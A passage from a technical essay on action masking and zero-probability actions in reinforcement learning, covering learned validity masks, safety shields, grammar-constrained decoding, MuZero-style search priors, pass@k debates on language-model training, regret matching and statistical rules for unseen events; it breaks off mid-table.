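In the chess example, U is 0.35, so with λ = 1 the derivative for the pawn move is 0.23. A penalty of 1 would give the same gradient on average, but the program would have to try the move. The calculation must use the unmasked probabilities, since U is always zero after masking.

Lassoued and colleagues handle some exclusions outside the network. When a machine breaks down, the program masks it and chooses the next best action. They reason that the agent wouldn't benefit from learning this mask, because a breakdown is an external event rather than a scheduling rule.

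### Predicting which actions are valid

Sometimes a validity oracle is available only during training. For example, a simulator can check whether a robot's movement is possible, but a real robot may have no program that does this. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore train the network to estimate the probability that each action is valid, using an additional output for each action and the true mask as the training labels. They call this feasibility classification. When the true mask is unavailable, the program allows every action whose estimate is above 0.5 and masks the rest.

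The paper compares two ways of training these outputs. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the classifier already gets right. KL-balanced loss also accounts for how far an error would change the policy. It gives a large weight to wrongly excluding an action with a probability of 0.6, and a small one to an error about an action that the policy almost never chooses. This weight depends on the logarithm of the masked probability, which would be infinite for an exact zero, so the program uses a logit of −20 for invalid actions in this calculation.

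The table gives average scores in Craftax for three kinds of network. Where there are two numbers, the first is with the true mask and the second is with predicted masks.

| Training | Network without memory | Recurrent network | Hybrid network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 26.9 | 36.7 | 43.9 |
| Mask only | 30.4 / −0.9 | 38.3 / −0.9 | 45.6 / −0.9 |
| Mask and focal loss | 24.6 / 13.7 | 39.2 / 27.5 | 45.0 / 21.2 |
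| Mask and KL-balanced loss | 28.7 / 28.6 | 38.1 / 36.4 | 48.8 / 43.2 |

KL-balanced loss clearly works better than focal loss when the agent has to rely on predicted masks. Zabounidis and colleagues report that the hybrid network's score drops by 2% without the true mask, but they are comparing its score of 43.2 with the 43.9 of an agent that never had a mask. The hybrid network scored 48.8 with the true mask, so by that comparison the drop was 11%.

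Agents trained without a mask had about the same final scores as agents with predicted masks. Only the network without memory did better with predicted masks, by 1.7 points. The main advantage of the combined method is therefore faster early learning, along with a list of predicted valid actions that a person can inspect and correct.

The classifiers were about 99% accurate, but a classifier that called every action invalid would be right 81% to 88% of the time, since so few actions are valid. With 43 actions, a 1% error rate also means an average of 0.43 errors per state. If the classifier calls a valid action invalid, the program gives that action a probability of exactly zero, however high its logit is.

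### Why some agents collapsed without the true mask

The mask-only agents' score of −0.9 doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier microRTS result, in which agents still performed fairly well without their mask, because the two tests were different. Huang and Ontañón removed the mask. Zabounidis and colleagues report −0.9 under predicted masks, although these agents had no outputs trained to predict validity. The appendix gives this as the reason for the collapse, but the paper doesn't specify what the program used as a mask instead.

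Craftax deducts 0.1 for each health point lost, so an agent that lost nine points and achieved nothing would score −0.9. The standard deviation between the four runs rounded to 0.0, and each run's score was an average over 10,240 games. An agent that only wasted many turns on invalid actions would probably have achieved something in a few of those games. One possible explanation is that an untrained predictor blocked nearly all the useful actions.

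In the simpler MiniHack task, the mask-only agents dropped from between 0.9 and 1.0 to between 0.1 and 0.3, which is closer to the partial success in microRTS. The environments also differ in how much an invalid choice harms the agent. In microRTS it wastes one of 200 steps, and nothing attacks the agent during the harvesting task, whereas in Craftax monsters can kill an agent that does nothing useful. Agents trained with a mask seem to lose performance without one, but how much they lose depends on the environment and on what replaces the mask.

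### Masks for poor actions and continuous actions

Some learned masks remove actions that the rules allow but that seem unpromising. Zabounidis and colleagues cite action elimination networks, which learn to suppress poor actions in programs that choose by estimated value, and Huang and Ontañón mention their use in text-based games. Such a mask can shorten a very long list of possible commands, but the program stops collecting evidence about an action once the mask removes it. An action that works 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row, so the program could exclude it by mistake after a series of early failures.

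When actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, a mask has to remove a range of actions, because the policy gives a probability density and any single angle already has a probability of zero. Suppose the policy draws an angle from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 degrees and a standard deviation of 5, and the designer forbids angles above 15 degrees. Before masking, the forbidden range has 16% of the probability.

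The program could replace every angle above 15 with 15, but exactly 15 degrees would then have a probability of 16%. It could instead set the density above 15 to zero and divide the rest by 0.84, which is the continuous version of an ordinary mask. The divisor changes with the policy's mean and standard deviation, so the gradient must include it. For a robot with many joints, the allowed region may have a complicated shape, and the divisor may be hard to compute. The policy could also choose a number between 0 and 1, which the program would convert into an allowed angle, so every output would be valid.

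### Safety shields

A safety shield is a program that checks an action after the policy has chosen it and replaces it if it is unsafe. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first is forbidden. A mask would give the other two probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. A shield that always substitutes the third action would give them 0.3 and 0.7. If the shield instead redrew from the policy until it got an allowed action, the probabilities would match the mask's, and this would take 2.5 draws on average.

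If a shield replaces a forbidden action but the program records the original action with the replacement's reward, the network may learn to choose the forbidden action more often. Recording the replacement avoids this, but PPO then also needs the probability that the shielded policy takes the replacement.

Checking only the current action may not be enough. In the king-in-check position, the practice opponent that must never capture a piece can move its king to h2 or block with the knight. If the pawn were on h2 instead of h3 and the knight were gone, capturing the rook would be the only legal move. A mask that excludes illegal moves and captures would then leave nothing to play. To prevent this, the shield would have to predict the other player's replies and avoid such positions several moves earlier.

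### Grammar masks for generated text

A program that generates text can use a mask to make its output follow a grammar, such as the syntax of a programming language. Before each token, the program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output and masks the others. The same method can enforce legal chess moves if a rules engine lists them. Every finished output is then valid, but masking one token at a time can distort the probabilities of whole outputs.

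Suppose a language model writes a chess move in two tokens, first the piece and then the rest of the move. In the king-in-check position, it gives R (rook) and K (king) a probability of 0.5 each. After R, it gives the legal capture xe1 a probability of 0.9 and illegal continuations 0.1. After K, it gives the legal square h2 a probability of 0.1 and the illegal square g1 0.9.

| Move | Without a mask | Given that the move is legal | With token-by-token masks |
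|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes e1 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| King to h2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Illegal moves | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Both R and K can begin a legal move, so the first mask removes neither. If the model chooses K, the second mask removes g1 and leaves h2 with a probability of 1. The model therefore plays the king move five times as often as it should.

Grammar-aligned decoding corrects this by taking account of what could follow each token. Let c(x) be the probability that the model, without any mask, would complete the partial output x correctly. The correct probability for the next token t is

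p(t | x, valid) = p(t | x) × c(xt) / c(x)

where xt is the partial output with t added. In the example, c is 0.9 after R and 0.1 after K, and it is 0.5 before the first token. R therefore gets 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9, and K gets 0.1.

For longer texts, the program can't check every possible continuation, so it estimates c from the outputs it has already generated. It starts with c = 1 for every partial output that the grammar allows, which is the same as ordinary masking. If the first output begins with K, the second mask removes 90% of the probability, so the program lowers c after K to 0.1. The probability of starting with K then falls from 50% to 9%. After an output that begins with R, that probability reaches the correct 10%. Long outputs have many more partial texts that need estimates, so early outputs may still be distorted.

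A simpler exact method generates complete outputs without a mask and discards the invalid ones. In the example this takes two attempts on average, but it would take a million if only one output in a million were valid.

### Actions missing from the mask

A mask excludes only the actions its designer has specified. In microRTS, the network draws the eight parts of an action independently, so separate masks on the parts can't exclude invalid combinations of individually valid parts, such as ordering a building to move. To exclude these, the designer would have to make the network draw the parts in sequence and let each mask depend on the earlier choices.

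Masks written by hand can also contain mistakes. Zabounidis and colleagues wrote theirs by copying the preconditions from each game's rules. For the MiniHack task, their appendix lists kicking as always valid in one place and as valid only next to a locked door in another.

Such a gap could arise with a forbidden action in the case of the practice opponent. Its designer might define a capture as a move onto a square that holds an enemy piece. This definition would miss en passant, in which a pawn captures an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares but lands on the empty square behind it. If the captures that fit the definition had a total probability of 0.5 and the en passant capture had 0.1, the mask would remove the captures that fit and double the probability of the en passant capture to 0.2.

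## Self-play, tree search and exploration

AlphaZero has no record of good games to copy, so it makes its own training examples with a tree search, which explores possible continuations before each move. The policy network's probability for a move serves as its prior, which tells the search how much attention to give the move. Silver and colleagues describe a loop with four steps:

1. From the current position, the program runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a path of moves, favouring those with a high prior, a high value or few visits, until it reaches a new position. There the network supplies priors and an estimate of the result.
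2. The program counts how often the simulations visited each move from the current position and divides by the total.
3. It draws a move in proportion to the visits, plays it, and repeats the process until the game ends.
4. Training shifts the network's probabilities towards the visit proportions, and its estimates towards the actual results.

The fourth step uses cross-entropy, with the visit proportions as targets. A move with 80 of the 800 visits has a target of 0.1, and a move with no visits has a target of exactly zero. Because the network's probabilities guide the search that produces its targets, a low probability can reinforce itself.

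### How small a prior can be

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of the game instead of using a rules engine in its search. At each position in the tree, MuZero selects the move with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + P(a) × √n / (1 + N(a)) × (1.25 + ln((n + 19,653) / 19,652))

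Q(a) is the average value the search has found after move a, on a scale from 0 to 1. P(a) is the prior, N(a) is the number of visits to move a, and n is the total number of visits to all moves from the current position. An unvisited move has a Q of 0, the lowest possible value, so only its prior can lead the search to try it.

Take a position with 800 visits whose best move has a value of 0.5.

1. The square root of 800 is 28.3.
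2. The last bracket is 1.25 + ln(20,453 / 19,652), or 1.29.
3. For an unvisited move, N(a) is 0, so the score is 28.3 × 1.29 = 36.5 times the prior.
4. This exceeds 0.5 only if the prior is above 0.5 / 36.5, or about 1.4%.

The table gives this threshold for other cases. The true thresholds are somewhat higher, mainly at low visit counts, because the best move also has a bonus.

| Visits to the position | Prior needed if the best move is worth 0.5 | Prior needed if it is worth 0.1 |
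|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| 800 | 1.4% | 0.27% |
| 10,000 | 0.30% | 0.06% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.002% |

The search eventually tries any move with a positive prior, because √n grows without limit. A move with a prior of zero always scores 0, while every move with a positive prior scores more than 0 after the first visit, so the search never tries the zero-prior move.

Two details of the program can break this rule. At the first selection n is 0, so all the scores are equal and the program needs a tie-break that favours positive priors. Also, if a loss counted as −1 and an unvisited move still had a Q of 0, a move with a prior of zero could outrank every legal move in a lost position. Leaving illegal moves off the candidate list avoids both problems.

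### Masks at every node and masks at the root

AlphaZero's search uses the rules engine to find the result of each move, the moves available next, and whether the game is over. It masks illegal moves at every position in the search tree. MuZero replaces the engine with neural networks. One network turns the current board into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second, the dynamics network, predicts the next hidden state from a hidden state and a move. A third gives the priors and value for any hidden state.

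MuZero masks illegal moves only at the root of its search tree, the current position, because it can query the environment for the legal moves there. Every move it plays is therefore legal, but its search can include illegal moves deeper in the tree. Schrittwieser and colleagues justify leaving the rest of the tree unmasked by observing that the network "rapidly learns not to predict actions that never occur" in its training games.

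The mask at the root keeps illegal moves from getting visits, so their training targets are always zero. Training lowers their priors but never to zero, as with moves that don't appear in recorded games, and the method relies on the remaining probability being too small to matter. If an illegal move has a prior of 0.1% at a node with 800 visits, it gets a visit only if the best alternative is worth less than about 0.036. At a node with 50 visits, the limit is 0.009. The search should therefore visit illegal moves mostly in positions that are nearly lost for the player to move.

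It also assumes that the lesson carries over to hidden states deep in the tree. MuZero trains its networks on sequences of five moves from games it has played, but a search can look further ahead and follow moves that were never played in those games. If the search tries an illegal move, the dynamics network still produces a hidden state, but no training example gives the correct value for that state. In the king-in-check position, the search might have White ignore the check and play the pawn to g4. If the network rated the result well for White, the search would overrate every line that leads to that position.

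MuZero's overall results suggest this does little harm. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, although Schrittwieser and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of illegal moves.

### Illegal moves in a learned search

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero with an extra network that draws the board a hidden state represents. They then examined searches in Gomoku, in which players place stones on a 15×15 grid and the first to get five in a row wins. One search tree contained a stone placed on an occupied point and several moves made after the game had ended. The drawings were accurate for the valid positions and blurry for the invalid ones.

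Moves in the search tree after the end of the game were mostly harmless. In one line, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the estimated value still favoured Black. Over 500 games, the estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end, because MuZero's training treats a finished game as a state that never changes and trains the network to keep predicting the same result. Positions past the end made up a larger share of the tree as the game neared its end and as the number of simulations increased.

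The search has no comparable safeguard against placing a stone on an occupied point. Guei and colleagues show an example of this, but they count only positions beyond the end of the game, so their study doesn't show how often the search breaks other rules. But their Go and Gomoku programs played better with more simulations, which suggests that illegal moves don't seriously harm large searches.

A low prior steers a search away from illegal moves only if the search uses priors. Oliveira and Oliveira (2022), in *Assessing Policy, Loss and Planning Combinations in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to try other methods, including variants of minimax, which evaluate every move from a position and so would examine an illegal move however small its probability. They therefore trained the network to predict the mask itself. They also explain that a common way of handling invalid actions, leaving the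 state unchanged and giving a negative reward, fails in a two-player game because the same player would have to move again, which breaks the alternation of turns. Of their three test environments, only noughts and crosses has illegal moves, so the experiments provide little evidence about predicted masks in chess or Go.

### Legal moves with a target of zero

Tree search can give a legal move a training target of zero, the same as an illegal move. With 800 simulations, the smallest positive target is 1/800, or 0.125%, and every unvisited move gets zero. For example, a network might give one move in a chess position a prior of 80% and the other 29 legal moves about 0.7% each. If the favoured move has a value of 0.5, the others fall short of the 1.4% prior needed for a visit, and all 800 visits go to the favoured move. Training then lowers the probabilities of the 29 legal moves that the search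 never examined.

Drawing the move at random in proportion to the visit counts still never selects a move with zero visits. Programs often raise each count to a positive power first, to make the choice more or less random, but a count of zero stays zero.

Training targets of zero don't necessarily prevent learning. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on the video game Ms. Pacman with only six simulations per move, although the game has eight possible actions. At least two actions therefore had a target of zero in every search, yet the policy improved rapidly. Different searches can miss different actions, and the network's shared weights combine the results. The policy may still fail to learn a move that every search misses.

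AlphaZero reduces this danger by adding random noise to the priors at the root during self-play. The noise is itself a list of probabilities over the legal moves, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. As in AlphaGo Zero, its predecessor, the noise makes up a quarter of the resulting prior:

P′(a) = 0.75 P(a) + 0.25 η(a)

A setting α controls how evenly the noise is spread. Silver and colleagues use 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, in inverse proportion to the typical number of legal moves. Values this low concentrate the noise on a few moves in each search. At the start of a chess game, with 20 legal moves, the noise raises a given move's prior from a negligible value to above 1.4% in about 27% of searches. Every few games, the search therefore has another chance to find a good move to which the network gave a negligible prior. The noise covers only legal moves, so it never raises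 the prior of an illegal one.

Most moves that the noise promotes are bad, however, and the visits they receive go into the training targets. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced the Go program KataGo, separates exploration from the targets. Once a move at the root has had one visit, KataGo guarantees it a minimum number:

forced visits = √(2 × P′(a) × n)

For a noisy prior of 2% and 800 total visits, this is about 6 visits, or 0.7% of the total. At 80,000 visits it would be about 57, or 0.07%, so the share of visits spent examining a bad move becomes negligible in a long search. Before training, KataGo subtracts the forced visits from the counts, except where the search found the move good enough to justify them, and drops moves left with a single visit. The targets can then contain more zeros than before, but only for moves the search has examined.

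*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) added forced visits and pruning to a different variant of AlphaZero and found that the variant learned more from the same amount of play. The paper calls its evidence "not definitive", and it tested the two changes only together, so most of the gain could come from either one.

Gumbel MuZero, which Danihelka and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, changes the target itself. It adds a multiple of each move's value to the network's logit for that move, then applies softmax. For unvisited moves, it uses an estimate of the position's average value, a step called completing the values. Suppose three legal moves have priors of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the search has visited only the first two and valued them at 0.6 and 0.3, and the estimated average is 0.55. With the values multiplied by 10, the targets are as follows.

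| Move | Prior | Value used | Weight: prior × exp(10 × value) | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.60 | 363 | 98.2% |
| Second | 0.08 | 0.30 | 1.6 | 0.4% |
| Third (no visits) | 0.02 | 0.55 (filled in) | 4.9 | 1.3% |

A target based on visits would have given the third move zero probability. Here the move's probability falls only from 2% to 1.3%, because the search found no evidence against it. The second move loses most of its probability because the search evaluated it and assigned it a low value.

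### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised the commentators, and many of them later considered it decisive. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about 1 in 10,000. A random choice among 250 legal moves would be 40 times as likely to select it.

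AlphaGo's search took its priors from a network trained on human games, so a move that humans almost never play started with a large handicap. Under MuZero's formula, with the best alternative worth 0.5, a move with a prior of 0.0001 would get its first visit only after about 945,000 visits to the position. This is only a rough estimate of the handicap, because AlphaGo used a different formula and constants, and its actual prior in that game may not have equalled the published figure. But the handicap was finite, whereas if the designers had deleted every move with a prior below 0.1%, no amount of search would have found this move. That cutoff would have looked harmless on a test of predicting human moves.

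### A language model that supplies its own legal moves

A language model can also replace the rules engine. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024, revised 2025), Schultz, Adamek and colleagues trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on text records of chess and three other board games. Given a position and a move, their multi-action-value model writes out the new position, the legal moves and a value for each. They tested its chess on puzzles and on randomly generated boards that would never occur in normal play.

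| Measure | Puzzles | Random boards |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen best move is legal | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Listed moves that are legal | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Legal moves that are listed | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| New position is correct | 100.0% | 99.6% |

The drop from 100.0% on puzzles to 99.6% on random boards matters because errors add up over a search. A search with 2,000 simulations would contain about eight wrong positions at the random-board rate, compared with at most about one at the puzzle rate.

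The model's list of legal moves also determines the priors. The search applies softmax to the values of the five best moves, gives the result a weight of 95%, and spreads the other 5% evenly over all the listed moves. With 30 moves on the list, each gets a prior of at least 0.17%. Without the evenly spread 5%, every move outside the top five would have a prior of zero. A legal move missing from the list still gets a prior of zero, and an illegal move that the model lists by mistake gets a nonzero prior. Schultz and colleagues shuffled the lists in the training data partly to prevent omissions, because a model that has learned a fixed order can't add a skipped move later in the list.

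If the model's output doesn't follow the required format, the program gives that node a value of minus infinity and never returns to it. Schultz and colleagues describe the search as robust to hallucinations for this reason, but the check only catches format errors. A correctly formatted illegal move or a board with a piece on the wrong square would pass, while a legal move could be discarded because of a formatting error. Search still raised the model's estimated chess rating from 2923 to 3209 with 2,000 simulations, which took about 12 minutes per move.

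### Learning from one's own samples

Many programs have no search and learn only from the actions they sample. As with sparse policies, if such a program wrongly gives an action zero probability, it never collects the data that could correct the mistake. Entropy regularisation helps to preserve a small positive probability, so the action can still be sampled, but the first success can take a long time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, or 10,000 for p = 0.0001.

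Data from another policy can help if that policy took the actions in question. When actions drawn from policy μ are used to estimate how well policy π would do, the standard correction is to multiply each reward by an importance weight, π(a|s)/μ(a|s). If μ chooses an action half as often as π would, each reward for that action is doubled.

Suppose π would choose a certain action 20% of the time, and this action earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. The true average reward of π is then 0.2.

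- If μ chooses the action 10% of the time, each success has a weight of 2, and the average is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, as it should be.
- If μ chooses it 0.1% of the time, the weight is 200. The average is still correct, but a typical error as small as 0.02 takes about 100,000 samples.
- If μ never chooses it, the estimate is 0 for any number of samples, and the data show no sign that anything is missing.

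The method therefore requires μ to give nonzero probability to every action that π might take. A program that explored with a mask or a top-k rule can't use its records to evaluate the actions that the mask or rule removed.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds solutions to a language model

The same question underlies a dispute about language models that began in 2025. Developers train these models on mathematics and programming problems by sampling solutions and rewarding the correct ones. If the base model, before this training, never produces a correct solution to a problem, its samples contain nothing to reward. The dispute is about whether this training teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally.

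Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) found that trained models did better with one attempt, but that base models overtook them as k grew. The paper concluded that the base models could already reach the trained models' solutions. A made-up example with two problems shows how such a reversal can happen.

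| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 95% | 0.01% | 47.5% | 51% |

Training has tripled the ordinary success rate while nearly eliminating a rare solution. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) similarly reports that training lost more of the base model's rare correct answers than it gained.

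*ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained a small model for much longer than usual on a wide range of tasks, and periodically reset the reference policy that limits how far training can move the model. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed at every attempt.

Another objection is that many tests check only the final answer, so a model can be right by luck. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a popular test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of finding the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Some of the base models' success at large k may therefore reflect guessing rather than reasoning.

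A softmax model that samples without top-k or top-p gives every text of limited length a positive probability, so no solution lies outside its support. The disagreement is about solutions too unlikely to be sampled in practice. A base model with a 1% success rate would still fail 256 times in a row about 8% of the time. A model can also sometimes improve at a hard problem without first sampling a success on it. Training on easier problems changes the shared weights, which might raise the success rate on the hard one from one in a million to one in a thousand, enough for correct samples to start appearing. This could reconcile the findings if short training on a narrow set of problems mostly concentrates probability, while long training on varied problems gives the model more opportunity to build up rare skills. However, the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

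### Regret matching in poker

Some learning methods routinely assign probabilities of exactly zero without getting stuck. Regret matching, the basis of many poker programs, keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the policy's average. It chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals and gives any action whose total is zero or less a probability of exactly zero.

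A poker program, for example, may have to choose between folding, calling and raising, while the value of each action changes with the opponent's strategy. It starts by giving the three actions equal probability.

| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in round 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Value in round 1 (average 0) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total regret after round 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability in round 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
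| Value in round 2 (average −2) | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Total regret after round 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Probability in round 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The probability of raising goes from zero to 0.75 although the program never raised in round 2. This is possible because the program calculates the value of every action in every round, so it still learns about actions that its policy gives zero probability. The final strategy averages the strategies from all rounds, so it can give a positive probability to an action that had zero probability in one of them.

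In large games, evaluating every action each time is too slow. Versions of the method that follow only one sampled line of play must give each action a positive chance of being tried, and they use importance weights to correct for the sampling. Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, skipped most actions with very negative totals in 95% of its training rounds. In the remaining 5% it evaluated every action, so that it could play an action again if it had wrongly dismissed it.

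## Calibration and the evidence needed for zero

Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is a standard for predictions only. If a program that predicts another poker player's moves gives folding a probability of zero, a single fold proves the prediction wrong. A program that plays poker can also give folding a probability of zero, but this means that the program itself will not fold, which is a choice rather than a prediction, so calibration does not apply.

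A policy that chooses actions can give a possible action zero probability if it loses nothing by never choosing it. In the king-in-check position, capturing the rook is clearly White's best move, so a strong program can give the legal king move to h2 a probability of zero. A program that predicts beginners' moves can't do this, because some beginners will step to h2. If 2% of them do, the correct prediction is 2%.

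Excluding invalid actions usually doesn't reduce the reward a policy can achieve. Zabounidis and colleagues argue that some valid action is always better, whether the environment ignores an invalid attempt, penalises it or blocks it. One exception is the chess program that could avoid losing by trying illegal moves forever at a small penalty. Excluding a valid action can do harm that is hard to see. In rock-paper-scissors, all three moves do equally well against an opponent who plays each equally often. But a player who never chooses rock loses an average of at least a third of a point per round to an opponent who exploits this, scoring a win as 1 and a loss as −1.

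### Events that have never occurred

An action that never appears in a million decisions of one kind may still have a nonzero probability. If its probability is p, the chance that it never occurs in n independent decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3.0. The 95% upper limit on p after a million decisions is therefore about 3 in a million. Statisticians call this 3/n limit the rule of three. Lowering the limit to one in a hundred billion, the value needed for a billion moves, would take 300 billion decisions in which the action never occurred.

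Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate instead of an upper limit. After s occurrences in n trials, the estimated probability is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, an action that never occurred in a million trials has an estimated probability of about one in a million. The rule assumes that, before any data, every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. This assumption gives no weight to the possibility that the action can't happen.

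One can include that idea by starting with a 50% belief that the action is impossible and otherwise treating all values of p as equally plausible. An impossible action never appears in the record, while a possible one is absent from all n trials with an average probability of 1/(n + 1). After a million trials without the action, the probability that it is possible falls to about one in a million. The predicted probability that it occurs on the next trial is then about one in a trillion, which is far lower than Laplace's estimate but still positive. It would be zero only if one had started out certain that the action was impossible.

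With more than two outcomes, Laplace's rule adds 1 to the count of each. Suppose the king-in-check position occurs 1,000 times and White always captures the rook. If the estimate covers all 4,672 of AlphaZero's outputs, the capture gets a probability of 1,001/5,672, or 18%, and the other 82% goes to moves that nobody played. If a rules engine first reduces the list to the three legal moves, the capture gets 99.8% and the other two get 0.1% each. Both estimates use the same data, so the difference comes entirely from knowing the rules.

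Good–Turing estimation measures the total probability of everything that hasn't yet occurred. The estimate is the share of observations whose outcome occurred exactly once. If 2,000 of 10,000 games reached a position after ten moves that no other game in the collection reached, the next game has about a 20% chance of reaching a new one. The reasoning has three steps:

1. An outcome with probability p occurs exactly once in n draws with probability n p (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.
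2. Dividing by n and adding up over all outcomes gives the average share of single occurrences, Σ p (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.
3. This is also the average total probability of the outcomes missing from a sample of n − 1 draws.

The estimate doesn't identify the missing outcomes, and it can be exactly zero when the data don't justify zero. If White captured the rook all 1,000 times, no move occurred exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the total probability of all other moves is 0. By the rule of three, that probability could still be as high as 0.3%.

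### Cromwell's rule

The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended never giving a probability of 0 or 1 to anything except statements that are logically false or true. He named this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to consider that it might be mistaken. The reason is Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

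If P(H) is zero, the posterior probability is also zero for any evidence to which Bayes' rule applies. Lindley's example was the hypothesis that the moon is made of green cheese. Someone who gives it a probability of one in a million, and then sees evidence a billion times more likely if it is true, should end up about 99.9% sure of it. Someone who started at zero would stay at zero even if astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

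Some philosophers defend a related principle, regularity, under which every possible event must have a positive probability. Besides the argument about learning, they offer one about betting. A person who gives a possible event zero probability should be indifferent to a bet that loses everything if the event happens and wins nothing if it doesn't. This indifference looks irrational because the bet can only do harm.

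The philosopher Alan Hájek replies that regularity can't hold when there are too many possibilities. If a dart can land on any point of a line, at most ten points can each have a probability of 0.1 or more, at most 100 can have 0.01 or more, and so on. So only countably many points can have positive probability, and a line has uncountably many. Defenders of regularity have proposed infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Hájek answers that a large enough set of possibilities causes the same problem for any such number system. Kenny Easwaran, another critic of infinitesimal probabilities, argues that one number need not express everything about a person's attitude to an event. A person can give an event zero probability without treating it as impossible, for instance by having a view about what would follow if it happened.

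These replies matter for a policy that chooses a steering angle, since every exact angle has probability zero and the policy still picks one. But they don't justify assigning zero to any move in a finite list of chess moves, since all of them can have positive probability.

Lindley's exception for logical truths also covers less than it seems to. The rules of chess make it illegal to push the pawn to g4 in the king-in-check position, and no observation could overturn that, but whether the next player to reach this position will push the pawn anyway is an empirical question about people and equipment.

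### Records from a server and moves at a board

An online chess server rejects illegal moves, so its game records contain only legal ones. At a real board, a player who overlooks the black rook can push the pawn to g4. Tournament rules normally give the opponent extra time after a first illegal move and the win after a second. The correct probability for the pawn move is therefore zero when predicting the server's records, and small but positive when predicting what a player does at the board. The written record of a tournament game may also omit the mistake, because the players return to the earlier position and continue with a legal move.

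Knowing how a server works can justify a much lower probability than counting can. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the server has an undiscovered fault, which lets through one illegal move in every million. The probability of finding an illegal move at any given point in its records is then one in a billion. To get the same limit from the rule of three, a researcher would need to observe three billion legal moves in a row. The remaining risk comes almost entirely from the software, and a researcher can reduce it by replaying the recorded games with a separate rules engine. This helps less if both programs share faulty code, or if the collection includes games of a chess variant with different rules.

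### Log loss and the Brier score

Researchers judge probabilistic predictions with scoring rules. Log loss, the cross-entropy that networks minimise in training, is −ln p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to what happened. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between each outcome's predicted probability and its actual value, which is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better for both. The table gives both scores for a yes-or-no event that occurs after a predictor has given it a low probability.

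| Predicted probability | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 1.96 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 2.00 |
| 0 | Infinite | 2 |

Under both rules, a predictor gets the best average score by giving the true probability, but the rules differ in how they penalize errors on rare events. If an event happens once in 10,000 times and a predictor always gives it zero, its average Brier score is worse than the best possible by 0.00000002, while its average log loss is infinite. A single wrong zero makes the average log loss infinite on any finite test, however good the other predictions are.

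Neither scoring rule suits every purpose. The Brier score barely changes when a probability drops from one in 10,000 to zero, although that drop determines whether a tree search can ever examine a move. Log loss penalizes the same drop infinitely, even if it would not change anyone's decision.

### What a mask gains and what a wrong mask costs

Suppose a program predicts the moves in a server's records and puts 5% of its probability on illegal moves in every position. Masking the illegal moves divides each legal move's probability by 0.95, so the log loss falls by −ln 0.95, or 0.051 nats per move. (A nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural.) If the model already puts 99.9% of its probability on legal moves, about what Karvonen measured for the larger of his chess models, the reduction is 0.001 nats. In the king-in-check example, where legal moves get 65% of the probability,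 the reduction is 0.43 nats.

Suppose the mask mistakenly leaves out some legal moves, such as en passant captures, and so excludes one played move in 10,000. Each of those moves has an infinite log loss, so the average is infinite too. But a test sample of 1,000 moves has a 90% chance of containing none of them, and the mask would then appear to be a pure improvement.

A soft mask avoids the infinity by subtracting a fixed number c from the logits of excluded moves instead of setting them to minus infinity. If ε is the share of played moves that the mask wrongly excludes, and u is the probability that the model puts on excluded moves before masking, the average log loss changes by

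εc + ln(1 − u + u exp(−c))

The first term is the loss from the mistakes, and the second is the gain from moving probability to the other moves. The table uses ε = 0.0001 and u = 0.05.

| Number subtracted from excluded logits | Change in log loss (nats per move) | Probability left on excluded moves |
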